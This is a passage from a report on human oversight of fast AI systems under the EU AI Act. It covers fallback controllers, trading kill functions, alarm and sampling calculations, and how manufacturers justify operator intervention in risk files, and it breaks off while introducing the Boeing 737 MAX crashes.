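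The driverless warehouse truck, for example, needs 2.25 metres to brake from 3 metres per second. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the truck can travel another 0.3 metres between checks, so the fallback has to brake when a person is less than 2.55 metres away. A supervisor who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 6.75 metres. If the sensors detect the person and the brakes respond immediately, the monitor can therefore protect somebody who steps out 5 metres ahead, but the supervisor cannot. To protect somebody who steps out 2 metres ahead, the truck would also need a speed cap of about 2.6 metres per second.

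### What the provider has to prove

The fallback method protects people only if several things are true:

- From every recoverable state, the fallback can keep the system in recoverable states, using only the braking or other power the hardware has.
- Every recoverable state meets the safety requirements.
- The monitor checks often enough that the system cannot leave the recoverable region between checks.
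- The monitor and the fallback both run in every control cycle. As *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the protection.
- The model behind the proof matches the real device, including worn brakes and wet floors.

None of these points requires proof that the AI's commands are safe. According to Hobbs and colleagues, safety verification therefore does not become harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat it every time the controller changes. This is an advantage for AI, which providers may retrain often. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

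Finding the recoverable region is difficult for complicated devices. The fallback may take over too late if the provider's estimate is too large, or unnecessarily if it is too small. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does most of the calculation in advance and adapts the region to current conditions while the system runs. In tests on a real robot with a controller trained by imitation, the monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the robot's control cycle. The worst case matters more because a single late decision can cause harm.

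*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance proof of the fallback with checks during operation, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. Jäger and colleagues object that such checks may not finish in time on a small processor.

Some designs adjust an unsafe command as little as necessary instead of switching controllers. Hobbs and colleagues consider these "safety filters" smoother than a sudden switch. Jäger and colleagues warn, however, that the filters can turn on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe region, which wears out motors and valves.

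The system also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If the AI regains control as soon as the state is recoverable, the system may keep switching back and forth. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) recommends waiting until the fallback has stabilised the system. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a human operator could instead assess the problem before returning control. This suits fast devices well because the automatic part works in milliseconds, while the operator can assess the problem for as long as the fallback remains safe.

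### False and missed triggers

A false trigger occurs when the fallback takes over unnecessarily, typically because of a noisy sensor, an overly wide safety margin or too small an estimate of the recoverable region. A missed trigger occurs when the fallback does not take over in time, for instance because a sensor fails to detect a person, the estimated region is too large, or the monitor has crashed. Widening the margin prevents some missed triggers but causes more false ones.

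The right balance between false triggers and missed ones depends on how much harm each does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors with Auto GCAS. Doors that reopen for no reason are a nuisance, so designers can accept many false triggers to keep the doors from closing on somebody. Unnecessary manoeuvres in a fighter aircraft are much worse. One pilot said a single unnecessary manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off, and they would then lose its protection.

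The developers of Auto GCAS therefore measured when people would act themselves. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, the developers decided that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. This margin leaves very little room for error, so it suits a system whose timing engineers can predict precisely. The provider of a medical AI system might choose a wider margin, but would have to consider that the fallback may treat the patient less well than the AI does.

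### Does automatic protection count as human oversight?

Recital 73 supports counting built-in limits as human oversight, because its oversight measures include constraints that the system cannot override. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, also treats these limits as oversight measures that the provider implements. VDE writes that providers "must" build them in, while the recital calls for them only "where appropriate".

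The practical argument is that automatic protection carries out a decision people made earlier, when they had time to think. Engineers choose the limits, and a clinician or plant manager may adjust them. The overseer can see how often the limits take effect and can take the device out of use.

The opposing argument relies on Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Under Article 15(4), providers can achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". A fallback controller fits this description closely. If the fallback counts as a robustness measure under Article 15, the provider must still show what a person can do about the remaining risk, since human oversight adds to the Act's other safeguards.

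EU machinery law supports treating automatic protection and supervision as separate. Under the Machinery Regulation's special rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless trucks, the control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while a remote supervisor is giving orders. Where a supervisory function is relevant, the machine must not be able to run unless that function is active. The supervisor needs a complete and accurate view of the machine and receives alerts about dangerous situations, but can only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position and state. Manufacturers cannot choose between protection and supervision, though legislators did not expect the supervisor to watch all the time.

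The opposing argument is strongest for limits that nobody can revisit, which Baum and Laux regard as ordinary design. But the same component can help satisfy both articles. A dose cap makes the pump more robust, and it is also part of human oversight if the overseer knows the cap, is told when it takes effect, and can have it changed or stop using the pump. A provider should describe these human tasks separately and not count the same risk reduction twice.

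The overseer does not always need the power to override a built-in protection. Recital 73 prevents only the system itself from overriding its constraints and leaves open whether a person may do so. Auto GCAS allows pilots to interrupt a recovery, choose between two levels of protection or switch the system off. This makes sense because a pilot may have information the system lacks, but it makes less sense where the limit protects other people from the operator's mistakes, as in financial markets.

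### Limits and kill functions in algorithmic trading

Article 14 does not cover algorithmic trading, although the EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2026), notes in a supervisory briefing that the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review. Trading firms have nonetheless had to combine automatic limits with human control for years, under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, which the European Commission drew up. Its main requirements resemble the measures a fast device needs:

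- Firms must automatically block orders with unusual prices, values or volumes, and limit how many messages they send to an exchange.
- After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee re-enables it.
- Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event.
- Firms must be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately, using a "kill functionality".
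- Firms must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, which is the market's version of a safe state.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders immediately, though the firm does not need one button for all its systems. ESMA's non-binding 2026 briefing distinguishes soft blocks, which a trader can override after a warning, from hard blocks, which stay in place unless the firm thoroughly reviews the limit, with its risk and compliance staff involved.

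A failure at the US trading firm Knight Capital shows why a stop has to be easy to recognise and use. On 1 August 2012, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, the firm's automated order router made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, almost 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million. It later settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission without admitting or denying most of the regulator's findings.

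The SEC found in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that Knight's router still contained a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. A technician copied new software to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked. On the eighth server, orders meant for the new software activated the old function, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. Another part of Knight's system could detect this but had no way to send that information to the router.

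Knight's staff had time to act. Before the market opened, the firm's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring tool gave no alerts, did not show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

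The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing blocked new orders once Knight exceeded it. Knight built up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and short sales. At the average rate these positions grew, they would have reached $2 million in less than a second. An automatic block could have enforced the limit at that point, but even an attentive person would have been too late.

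A person could still have prevented much of the loss by disconnecting the router after a few minutes. But Knight had no procedure for halting it, and its technicians tried to find the fault while it kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

The current EU rules address several of these failures. ESMA expects firms to check the combined size of the smaller orders that an algorithm creates from a larger one, so that a runaway loop cannot exceed the original order. Article 14 requires a way to stop the system, but it sets no deadline for alerts and does not specify whether the overseer should find the cause of a problem before stopping the system. Knight's experience suggests that a provider should design the stop so that an overseer can use it safely before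 anyone knows what has gone wrong.

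## Oversight through settings, alarms and later review

Suppose an AI system controls the traffic lights at ten junctions in a town and decides 10,000 times a day when to change them. Occasionally it gives cars a green light while a slow walker is still on the crossing. Nobody in the control room could notice and reverse this before the cars start to move. A built-in limit can guarantee a minimum crossing time, but some people need longer.

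The town can still oversee the controller. Before it acts, somebody decides whether to use it, at which junctions and with what settings. Between light changes, staff can check that its cameras and software are working. Afterwards, they can look at what it did and correct it before it repeats a mistake.

### Choosing when and how to use the system

Unlike later review, a decision made in advance can prevent even the first injury. Article 14(4)(d) mentions only the choice not to use the system in a particular situation, but an overseer can often take a less drastic step. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital uses AI to find bleeding in head scans. A safety officer reviews the tool's error patterns, and a committee restricts its use to certain groups of patients.

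Such restrictions help most when errors cluster under particular conditions. Suppose the traffic controller is wrong in 0.1% of its decisions, or about ten times a day. It makes a tenth of its decisions in heavy rain, when its error rate is 0.55%, compared with 0.05% the rest of the time. An overseer who switches to a fixed timetable in heavy rain would prevent 55% of all errors while giving up a tenth of the AI's decisions, provided the timetable is safe. If the error rate were the same in all weather, the switch would prevent only a tenth of the errors.

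The overseer needs to know the error rate in different conditions to make this choice. If the provider publishes only the overall error rate of 0.1%, the town has no reason to treat rain differently.

Settings fail when nobody foresaw the danger or when nobody revisits them. They can also become less safe over time. If drivers complain about long waits, an operator may shorten the pedestrian phase a little each year. The provider can prevent this by limiting how far each setting can be changed and testing the system across that whole range.

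Testing the whole range also protects the deployer, who would take on the provider's duties by making a "substantial modification". The Act limits this term to changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and CEN-CENELEC's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) reproduces the definition in slightly adapted form. A town that stays within the assessed range should therefore not be making a substantial modification.

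### The draft European standard, prEN 18229-3

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on a standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3. According to the contents page in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by the German standards institute DIN, the standard has clauses on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" and the "reaction timeframe". The part on measures that deployers carry out also has a clause on "limitations on residual risk", where residual risk means the risk left after all risk-control measures.

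The titles show that the drafters have considered systems too fast for anyone to stop, but they don't show what the provider of such a system would have to do. The clause on infeasibility, at most a page long, could allow the provider to substitute other measures, require additional ones or only require the provider to document the problem. DIN sells the draft from €105.20, and its wording may still change.

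CEN and CENELEC originally planned a single standard for logging, transparency and human oversight. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), still referred to that plan in its oversight guide, which offers recommendations until the harmonised standards are ready. Oversight now has a separate document that applies to all sectors. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires that document to cover every element of Article 14 and, where applicable, include test methods and objectively verifiable criteria.

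BSI, the British standards body, published the draft on 30 July 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and DIN followed on 7 August. The public enquiry, in which national members vote and anyone can comment, ended in Germany on 7 October. DIN still listed the document as a draft in mid-November, and the result of the vote does not seem to have appeared by early December. Outsiders cannot easily follow the comments. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, which led to an inquiry, asked for the standards committees' minutes and working documents to be made public.

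If the vote is positive, CEN and CENELEC can publish the standard without a second, formal vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) describes this as one of several exceptional measures to save time. The goal was to have the main AI standards available by the end of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

A negative vote would not necessarily mean a long delay. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), the draft standard on quality management failed to get enough votes in an enquiry that closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. By July, Luxembourg's standards body listed the standard as published, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la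 primera norma armonizada* (2026). At the same pace, the oversight standard would reach the Official Journal in about June 2027, about five months before Article 14 starts to apply to the listed uses. But the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it.

### Three kinds of measure

The draft's contents page divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The table uses these terms in their ordinary sense, which may differ from the standard's definitions.

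| Measure | What goes in | What the person does | Harm it can prevent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Live data on the system's sensors, software and surroundings | Looks for signs of trouble, then repairs or suspends the system | Even the first wrong action, if the fault shows beforehand | Some faults show only when the system acts, and people stop paying attention |
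| Alert-triggered intervention | A signal that a measured value has passed a limit | Investigates, and changes the settings or stops the system | The rest of a series of wrong actions | The alarm may not measure the relevant error, or nobody may respond |
| Retrospective review | Logs, recordings and complaints | Judges past actions and has the cause of any error corrected | Repetition of the error | It comes too late for the first victim, and reviewers see only some of the errors |

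### Checking the system between actions

Many faults exist for days before they hurt anyone. Suppose the traffic controller relies on a camera to tell whether anyone is still on a crossing, and the camera fails about once every 1,000 days. If a technician inspects it every 30 days, a failure goes unnoticed for 15 days on average, so the camera is not working about 1.5% of the time. If the camera instead tests itself every hour and a technician repairs it four hours after an alert, the average failure lasts 4.5 hours, and the camera is not working only about 0.02% of the time, assuming the self-test detects every failure.

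Such checks matter most for protective devices that rarely act. If a device acts once a year, its user has almost no actions to review, but can check every day whether it is ready to act.

According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring works less well when warning signs are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems. Since people are bad at watching for rare events, software should do most of the watching. People are more useful for things the software has no data on, such as a street festival that will fill the crossings with children.

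Monitoring can also detect drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data. aai-institute's *Human Oversight* links automated drift tracking to Article 14(4)(a), because tracking helps people understand what the system can still do, and to point (e), because they can respond by having the system retrained. But monitoring gives no warning of an isolated error, such as the AI misjudging one person with an unusual walking frame while the camera and software are working normally.

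### Where to set an alarm

An alarm can respond to the system's mistakes as well as to broken parts. Predicting how long a pedestrian will need is difficult for the AI, but a separate program can detect its mistakes by counting how often someone was still on the road when the cars got a green light, which is much easier.

Suppose this normally happens ten times a day, and a faulty software update raises the daily count to 100. The alarm sounds when the count reaches a set number. The count also varies by chance, so some alarms will be false.

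| Alarm sounds at | False alarms in normal operation | Time to detect the faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| 15 events in a day | One every 12 days | 3.6 hours |
| 20 events in a day | One every 290 days | 4.8 hours |
| 25 events in a day | One every 58 years | 6 hours |

These figures assume that the events are independent and equally likely at any hour, and that the update takes effect when the day's count begins. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 would detect the fault 2.4 hours earlier and prevent about ten dangerous light changes. It would also produce a false alarm every 12 days, which could cause alarm fatigue.

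The response to an alarm often matters more than the exact limit that triggers it. If the alarm sounds in the evening and nobody is allowed to switch to the fixed timetable until morning, another 50 dangerous light changes could happen in those 12 hours. The night operator therefore needs permission to make the switch alone, before anyone has found the cause.

An alarm detects only what its designers chose to measure. If the update also made the lights unsafe for cyclists, a program that counts pedestrians would not detect the danger.

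### How many errors a random sample finds

Reviewers can find problems that nobody thought to measure, but they can rarely examine every decision. If they check *n* randomly chosen decisions and the system is wrong in a share *p* of all decisions, the chance that the sample includes at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1%, reviewers must sample about 2,995 decisions to have a 95% chance of including an error. If they check 100 of the traffic controller's 10,000 decisions a day, reaching that sample takes 30 days. The controller makes about 300 errors in that time.

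The calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that reviewers recognise every error they see. The second assumption is optimistic, given how often the radiologists in the mammography experiments accepted wrong outputs. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors in their sample, they need 60 days, during which about 600 errors occur.

Surprisingly, the number of errors that occur before reviewers are likely to find one barely depends on how often the system makes them. For a 95% chance, it is roughly:

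*errors before detection* ≈ 3 / (*share of errors reviewed* × *share of those recognised*)

With 1% of errors reviewed and all of them recognised, this gives 300 errors. If the controller were wrong only once in 100,000 decisions, reviewers would need over eight years to have a 95% chance of finding an error, and about 300 errors would again occur first. A more accurate system causes less harm per day, but random sampling takes longer to reveal its faults. To find a problem after fewer errors, the town would have to review a larger share of decisions. At the original error rate, reviewing 1,000 decisions a day would reduce the figure to about 30 errors over three days.

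Complaints can work better than random sampling. If one error in 20 leads to a complaint that somebody reads and takes seriously, the town has a 95% chance of learning about the problem within about 60 errors, or six days.

### Targeted sampling

Reviewers can find errors much faster if software selects which decisions they review. Suppose an automatic check flags 100 decisions a day, for instance because someone was near the kerb when the lights changed, and these include eight of the day's ten errors. The error rate among flagged decisions is then 8%, so reviewers need to examine only 36 of them for a 95% chance of seeing an error, which they can do within a day. If they review flagged decisions as they come in, the system will probably have made fewer than four errors by the time they have examined 36.

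| How the town finds errors | Time until a 95% chance of finding one | Errors by then |
|---|---|---|
| Random review of 100 decisions a day | 30 days | 300 |
| The same, with half of the errors recognised | 60 days | 600 |
| Random review of 1,000 decisions a day | 3 days | 30 |
| Complaints about one error in 20 | 6 days | 60 |
| Review of 100 flagged decisions a day | About 9 hours | 4 |

Under targeted sampling, reviewers look only at flagged decisions and never see the other two errors a day. Those errors may have a different cause, perhaps one that affects people the camera does not detect at all. If the town used 20 of its 100 daily reviews for a random sample of unflagged decisions, reviewers would need about two years for a 95% chance of finding an error, because errors are so rare among those decisions. A separate source of information, such as reports from crossing guards or a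 temporary second camera, would probably work better.

A single error also does not show that the system has become worse, because some errors are normal. Reviewers who check 100 random decisions a day should find about three errors a month at the usual rate, and about six if the rate has doubled. Even at the usual rate, they would find six or more in about one month in twelve. The provider should therefore tell deployers how many errors to expect and how many should prompt action. However, some errors, such as one that nearly killed somebody, justify suspending the system at once.

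### From finding an error to preventing the next one

The CEN-CENELEC draft on quality management defines a corrective action as one that eliminates the cause of a problem and prevents it from recurring. Under this definition, after a reviewer records that the controller cut a crossing short, somebody still has to find out why, change the setting or software, and check that the change worked. If this takes five days, the controller will make another 50 errors at its usual rate unless the overseer suspends it.

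The reviewer needs a log that shows what the camera detected, which settings were active and what the controller did. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* has a separate draft part on logging, which went to public enquiry in May 2026. If the log contained only the final output, the reviewer could see that the lights changed too early, but not whether the camera or the AI caused the error.

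If a device seldom acts, one deployer's log may be too short to show any errors. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a device that acts once a year and is wrong 1% of the time. Each patient would see an error about once every 100 years on average, while a provider that receives all the logs would see about ten a year. The provider could then warn every user or change the software on all the devices. This kind of review depends on users or hospitals sending their data to the provider.

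### When these measures are enough

Settings, alarms and later review are most convincing as oversight when each error does little harm or people can undo it. If the traffic controller makes a bus wait too long, the passengers lose a minute, and the town can correct the timing the following week. These measures are less convincing when an error could cause a fatal collision, which nobody can undo.

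The error rate and the severity of harm have to be considered together. If one in 10,000 of the controller's errors injures somebody, the 300 errors during a month of random sampling would cause 0.03 injuries on average. If one in 100 does, the same 300 errors would cause three. Random review might be adequate in the first case, as long as the town can tolerate the continuing risk at the normal error rate. In the second case, the town would need much faster detection and probably a longer minimum crossing time.

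Overseers also need the authority to suspend the system quickly. Gaube and colleagues count permission to act, along with skills and willingness, as part of an overseer's ability to intervene. VDE points out that Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. In practice, the deployer needs a named person who can suspend the system at any hour, and a safe fallback. A town whose traffic lights have no fixed timetable to fall back on may keep a faulty controller running because having no working lights would be worse.

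Settings, alarms and later review are weakest where a single wrong action could kill. In those cases, the provider needs strict conditions of use, frequent checks of the device and built-in limits that together make the first wrong action unlikely enough.

### Is later review oversight "in use"?

Article 14(1) requires oversight of high-risk AI systems "during the period in which they are in use". A critic could argue that someone who reads last week's logs is monitoring the system, not overseeing it. The Act has separate duties for monitoring. Article 72 obliges providers to track how their products perform after sale, and Article 26(5) obliges deployers to monitor the system's operation. Article 14 would add very little if those activities were enough to satisfy it.

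The EU's data protection supervisor provides some support for this view. In a paper on automated decision-making, EDPS (2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. It considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind, because the operator can still intervene.

However, a system remains in use between one action and the next. If a reviewer discovers on Tuesday that the controller cut crossings short on Monday, and lengthens the pedestrian phase that evening, the reviewer has intervened in a system in use. Article 14(4)(a) also requires that an overseer be able to monitor the system. The EDPS paper accepts that oversight can happen at other stages, including before deployment, and Gaube and colleagues explicitly extend it beyond real-time intervention.

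The standards bodies also use the term broadly. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, a draft international standard, applies it to "human control and monitoring". The European draft lists retrospective review under the heading "Human Oversight measure categories". Neither draft determines what the Act means, but a provider who counts later review as oversight at least follows the usual terminology.

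The critic is still right about reviews that cannot change anything. The town's reviewers are only monitoring the controller if they report to an office that has no power over it, or if they finish after the town has replaced the system. To count as oversight, a review must reach someone who can change or suspend the system while it is still in service, soon enough to prevent a meaningful share of the remaining harm. A provider should therefore specify how often reviews take place, who acts on them and how quickly.

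## How a manufacturer can justify oversight as a risk-control measure

Suppose a radiotherapy machine uses AI to track a lung tumour as the patient breathes, and steers the beam to follow it. If the AI loses track of the tumour, the beam hits healthy tissue. A radiographer watches from a control room and can switch the beam off. To count the radiographer as a safeguard, the manufacturer has to estimate how many injuries the radiographer would prevent and support that estimate with evidence.

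The manufacturer's justification for oversight as a risk-control measure belongs in the product's risk file. Article 9 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to run a documented risk-management process throughout the system's life.

### The order of controls in Article 9 and ISO 14971

A provider cannot simply choose the cheapest risk-control measure. The list in Article 9(5), on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, starts with design and ends with information for the deployer. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, gives nearly the same list as an explicit order of priority.

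| Priority | Article 9(5) | ISO 14971 | Example in the radiotherapy machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible | Inherently safe design and manufacture | The beam cannot move outside a small area around the planned target |
| 2 | Where appropriate, mitigate and control the risks that remain | Protective measures in the device or its manufacture | A separate monitor switches the beam off if it disagrees with the AI |
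| 3 | Give deployers the information Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training | Information for safety and, where appropriate, training for users | The manual explains what a tracking failure looks like on the screen |

The measures at the top depend least on people. A beam that cannot leave the target area protects every patient, whoever is on duty, while a warning in the manual helps only if the radiographer remembers it at the right moment.

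Under Article 9(5), someone must judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but the paragraph does not mention benefits. ISO 14971, by contrast, lets a manufacturer weigh the benefits if a risk remains too high and further controls are not practicable. Chakraborty and Setty (2026), in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*, note that approval of a medical device depends on whether its benefit outweighs its risk. A company that makes AI for traffic lights cannot rely on that device rule, so it would have to argue that benefits help determine whether a risk is "acceptable". This reading is plausible, but the Act does not state it.

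It is also unclear how far a provider must go with design before it turns to other measures. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks through design "as far as possible", and the final text changed this to "as far as technically feasible". Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), interprets Article 9(5) as a version of the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which a provider can stop when further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. The wording does not obviously support this, because a second sensor can be technically feasible and still very expensive. A provider that leaves out a design control because of its cost therefore takes a legal risk.

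### Alarms, buttons and instructions

In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's AI Board published answers to common questions about medical AI. They said that human oversight can count as an existing risk-management measure, such as a stop button, and that manufacturers should then follow the usual order of priority: safe design, protective measures such as alarms, and information for safety.

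Different parts of oversight therefore belong at different levels. An alarm and a beam-off button for the radiographer are protective measures, while an instruction to the same radiographer to "monitor the treatment" is only information. The instruction also doesn't specify what to look for or what action to take, so nobody can test whether the radiographer has followed it.

An alarm still depends on somebody responding. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, treats an alarm that protects against major accidents as part of a chain that also includes the sensor, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses. For the radiotherapy machine, the chain includes the camera that detects the problem, the radiographer and the switch that cuts the beam. A manufacturer that tests only the alarm has not shown that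 the whole chain works.

Medical device makers can put this analysis in the risk file they already keep, because Article 9(10) lets them combine the AI Act's risk management procedures with those under the device rules, and MDCG strongly encourages this. But an existing file may not cover oversight in enough detail, since the device rules do not require it. Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* (May 2026) recommends designing devices to meet the AI Act's oversight requirements.

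The MDCG document is not legally binding and predates the 2026 amendments. In December 2025, the Commission proposed removing most medical AI from the AI Act's scope, but the legislators did not adopt this in their May 2026 agreement on the amendments. The industry association MedTech Europe says that the device rules are still being revised and that this gives the industry another chance to discuss how the two laws fit together.

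### Nine steps to a justification

Neither Article 9 nor ISO 14971 contains a procedure specifically for justifying oversight. A manufacturer could build one from their general requirements:

1. Name the hazard and the sequence that leads to harm. In the radiotherapy machine, the patient coughs, the AI loses the tumour, the beam points at healthy lung, and the radiation damages it.
2. Estimate the time to harm for each sequence. Suppose a misdirected beam takes two minutes to cause serious damage at the normal dose rate.
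3. Apply design controls first. The manufacturer limits how far the beam can move and adds the independent monitor before it relies on the radiographer.
4. State what the person must do. For example, "press beam-off if the tumour leaves the marked outline for more than one breath".
5. Show that they can do it in time. This means comparing the slower radiographers with the faster failures, not the averages.
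6. Test it with representative users, meaning radiographers with ordinary training and workloads, and not the engineers who designed the screen.
7. Check that intervening creates no greater risk. The manufacturer has to consider both correct and mistaken interventions.
8. Judge the residual risk, first for this hazard and then for the whole machine.
9. Document the reasoning and monitor whether it holds after sale. If hospitals report more tracking failures than expected, the manufacturer has to redo the calculation.

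Several of these steps have a direct basis in the law. Article 9(8) requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand. This makes it harder to run a test, see that 70% of radiographers responded in time, and then decide that 70% was enough. Article 9(5) also requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer. MDCG adds that manufacturers must validate human oversight, along with accuracy and robustness.

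The fourth step can show that a measure lacks a defined response. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* lists a defined response and enough time to carry it out among the principles for a good alarm. A manufacturer that cannot describe the response should not claim that the alarm reduces the risk.

### How much a person reduces the risk

Suppose the AI loses the tumour ten times a year across all the machines in use, and the independent monitor fails to switch the beam off in 1% of these cases. Without a radiographer, the expected number of injuries is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. With a radiographer, it is:

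*injuries a year* = *hazardous events a year* × *chance the safeguard fails* × *chance the person then fails*

If we apply the time-reliability formula with the same illustrative median and spread as before, about 16% of radiographers would be too late if they had two minutes, and over 99% would be too late if they had ten seconds.

| Protection | Chance that the person fails | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
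| Monitor alone | No person | 0.1 |
| Monitor and a radiographer with two minutes | 16% | 0.016 |
| Monitor and a radiographer with ten seconds | 99.5% | 0.0995 |
| Better monitor that fails in 0.1% of cases | No person | 0.01 |

The radiographer prevents most of the remaining injuries when there are two minutes to react, but only about one injury every 2,000 years when there are ten seconds, using the same button. A better monitor would prevent more injuries than the radiographer does in either case, which is a practical reason to improve the design first.

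The real failure rate would be higher, because the 16% covers only late responses.

These figures are also hard to confirm after sale. If the monitor fails once every ten years across all the machines, radiographers get one real chance per decade to intervene. The manufacturer would learn almost nothing about how well they respond from several years without injuries. It would have to simulate failures to find out, and test the monitor's failure rate as well.

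The calculation so far leaves out the harm a person can do by intervening. Switching off a radiotherapy beam needlessly usually only delays treatment, but stopping a surgical robot could leave a blood vessel half closed. Suppose a surgeon overseeing such a robot also reduces injuries from 0.1 to 0.016 a year, preventing 0.084. If the surgeon stops the robot needlessly 12 times a year, and one in 100 of these stops causes an equally serious injury, the stops add 0.12 injuries a year. Patients would then be safer without the stop button, or with one that lets the robot finish closing the vessel first.

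### Why the failures must be independent

Multiplying the two failure rates gives the right answer only if the person is just as likely to succeed when the safeguard has failed as at any other time. This is often untrue, because one fault can disable both.

Suppose the monitor and the radiographer's screen use the same X-ray detector, and the detector causes half of the monitor's failures. In those cases the radiographer sees a normal picture and does nothing. Of the 0.1 monitor failures a year, 0.05 therefore lead straight to an injury. The radiographer misses 16% of the other 0.05, which adds 0.008. The total is 0.058 injuries a year, over three and a half times the original estimate. Even if the detector caused only a tenth of the monitor's failures, the total would be about 0.024, roughly one and a half times the original estimate.

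Human behaviour can create the same problem. Automation complacency may lead a radiographer to stop watching the screen. A more attentive radiographer may see the beam drift but wait for the monitor to react. If radiographers wait for one of their two minutes before responding, about half will respond too late, and the expected number of injuries rises from 0.016 to about 0.05.

### How much credit process safety gives to operators

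Chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades. Their engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the failure rates of separate safeguards, as in the radiotherapy example. According to Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), each layer must be independent of the others and of the event that started the problem. It must also be able to stop the accident, which includes acting fast enough, and the plant must maintain it and validate its failure rate. Because human error rates are hard to estimate and measure, some companies don't count operators as a safeguard in the calculation.

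The British regulator, HSE, is a little more generous. It notes that engineers typically assume an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. HSE considers a different figure only where the company has taken exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training, and keeps reviewing them.

HSE's guidance on operator response also sets stricter requirements for larger claims of risk reduction. A company can treat an alarm that relies on an operator as a "low integrity" function if it claims that the alarm reduces the risk by a factor of ten at most. If it claims more, the whole arrangement counts as a safety instrumented system, for which HSE points to a separate functional-safety standard, BS EN 61511.

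The limit would greatly change an optimistic manufacturer's injury estimate. If radiographers had five minutes to respond, the time-reliability formula would give a 1.1% chance of a late response and 0.0011 expected injuries a year. With the process industry's usual one-in-ten assumption, expected injuries would be 0.01 a year, nine times as high. The higher estimate is probably closer to the truth, because most of the ways a person can fail over five minutes are unrelated to reaction time.

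HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) gives three examples of operators who would receive no credit in LOPA because they are not independent. One relies on the sensor and alarm of the ordinary control system. Another acts through equipment, such as a valve, that a different safeguard also uses. The third has other demands on their time. Many hospital staff would receive no credit for this last reason, since they often look after several patients at once.

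These rules are a useful check, although they do not bind the makers of AI systems and a radiographer's work differs from a plant operator's. A manufacturer that claims its users will fail less than one time in ten is claiming higher reliability than British regulators normally accept for trained operators in a well-designed control system, and should have unusually good evidence.

### The assumed pilot response on the Boeing 737 MAX

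Two air crashes show the danger of relying on an untested assumption about how people will respond. Both involved the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a function called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS was conventional automation, not AI. It could activate when just one sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

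A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, a sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

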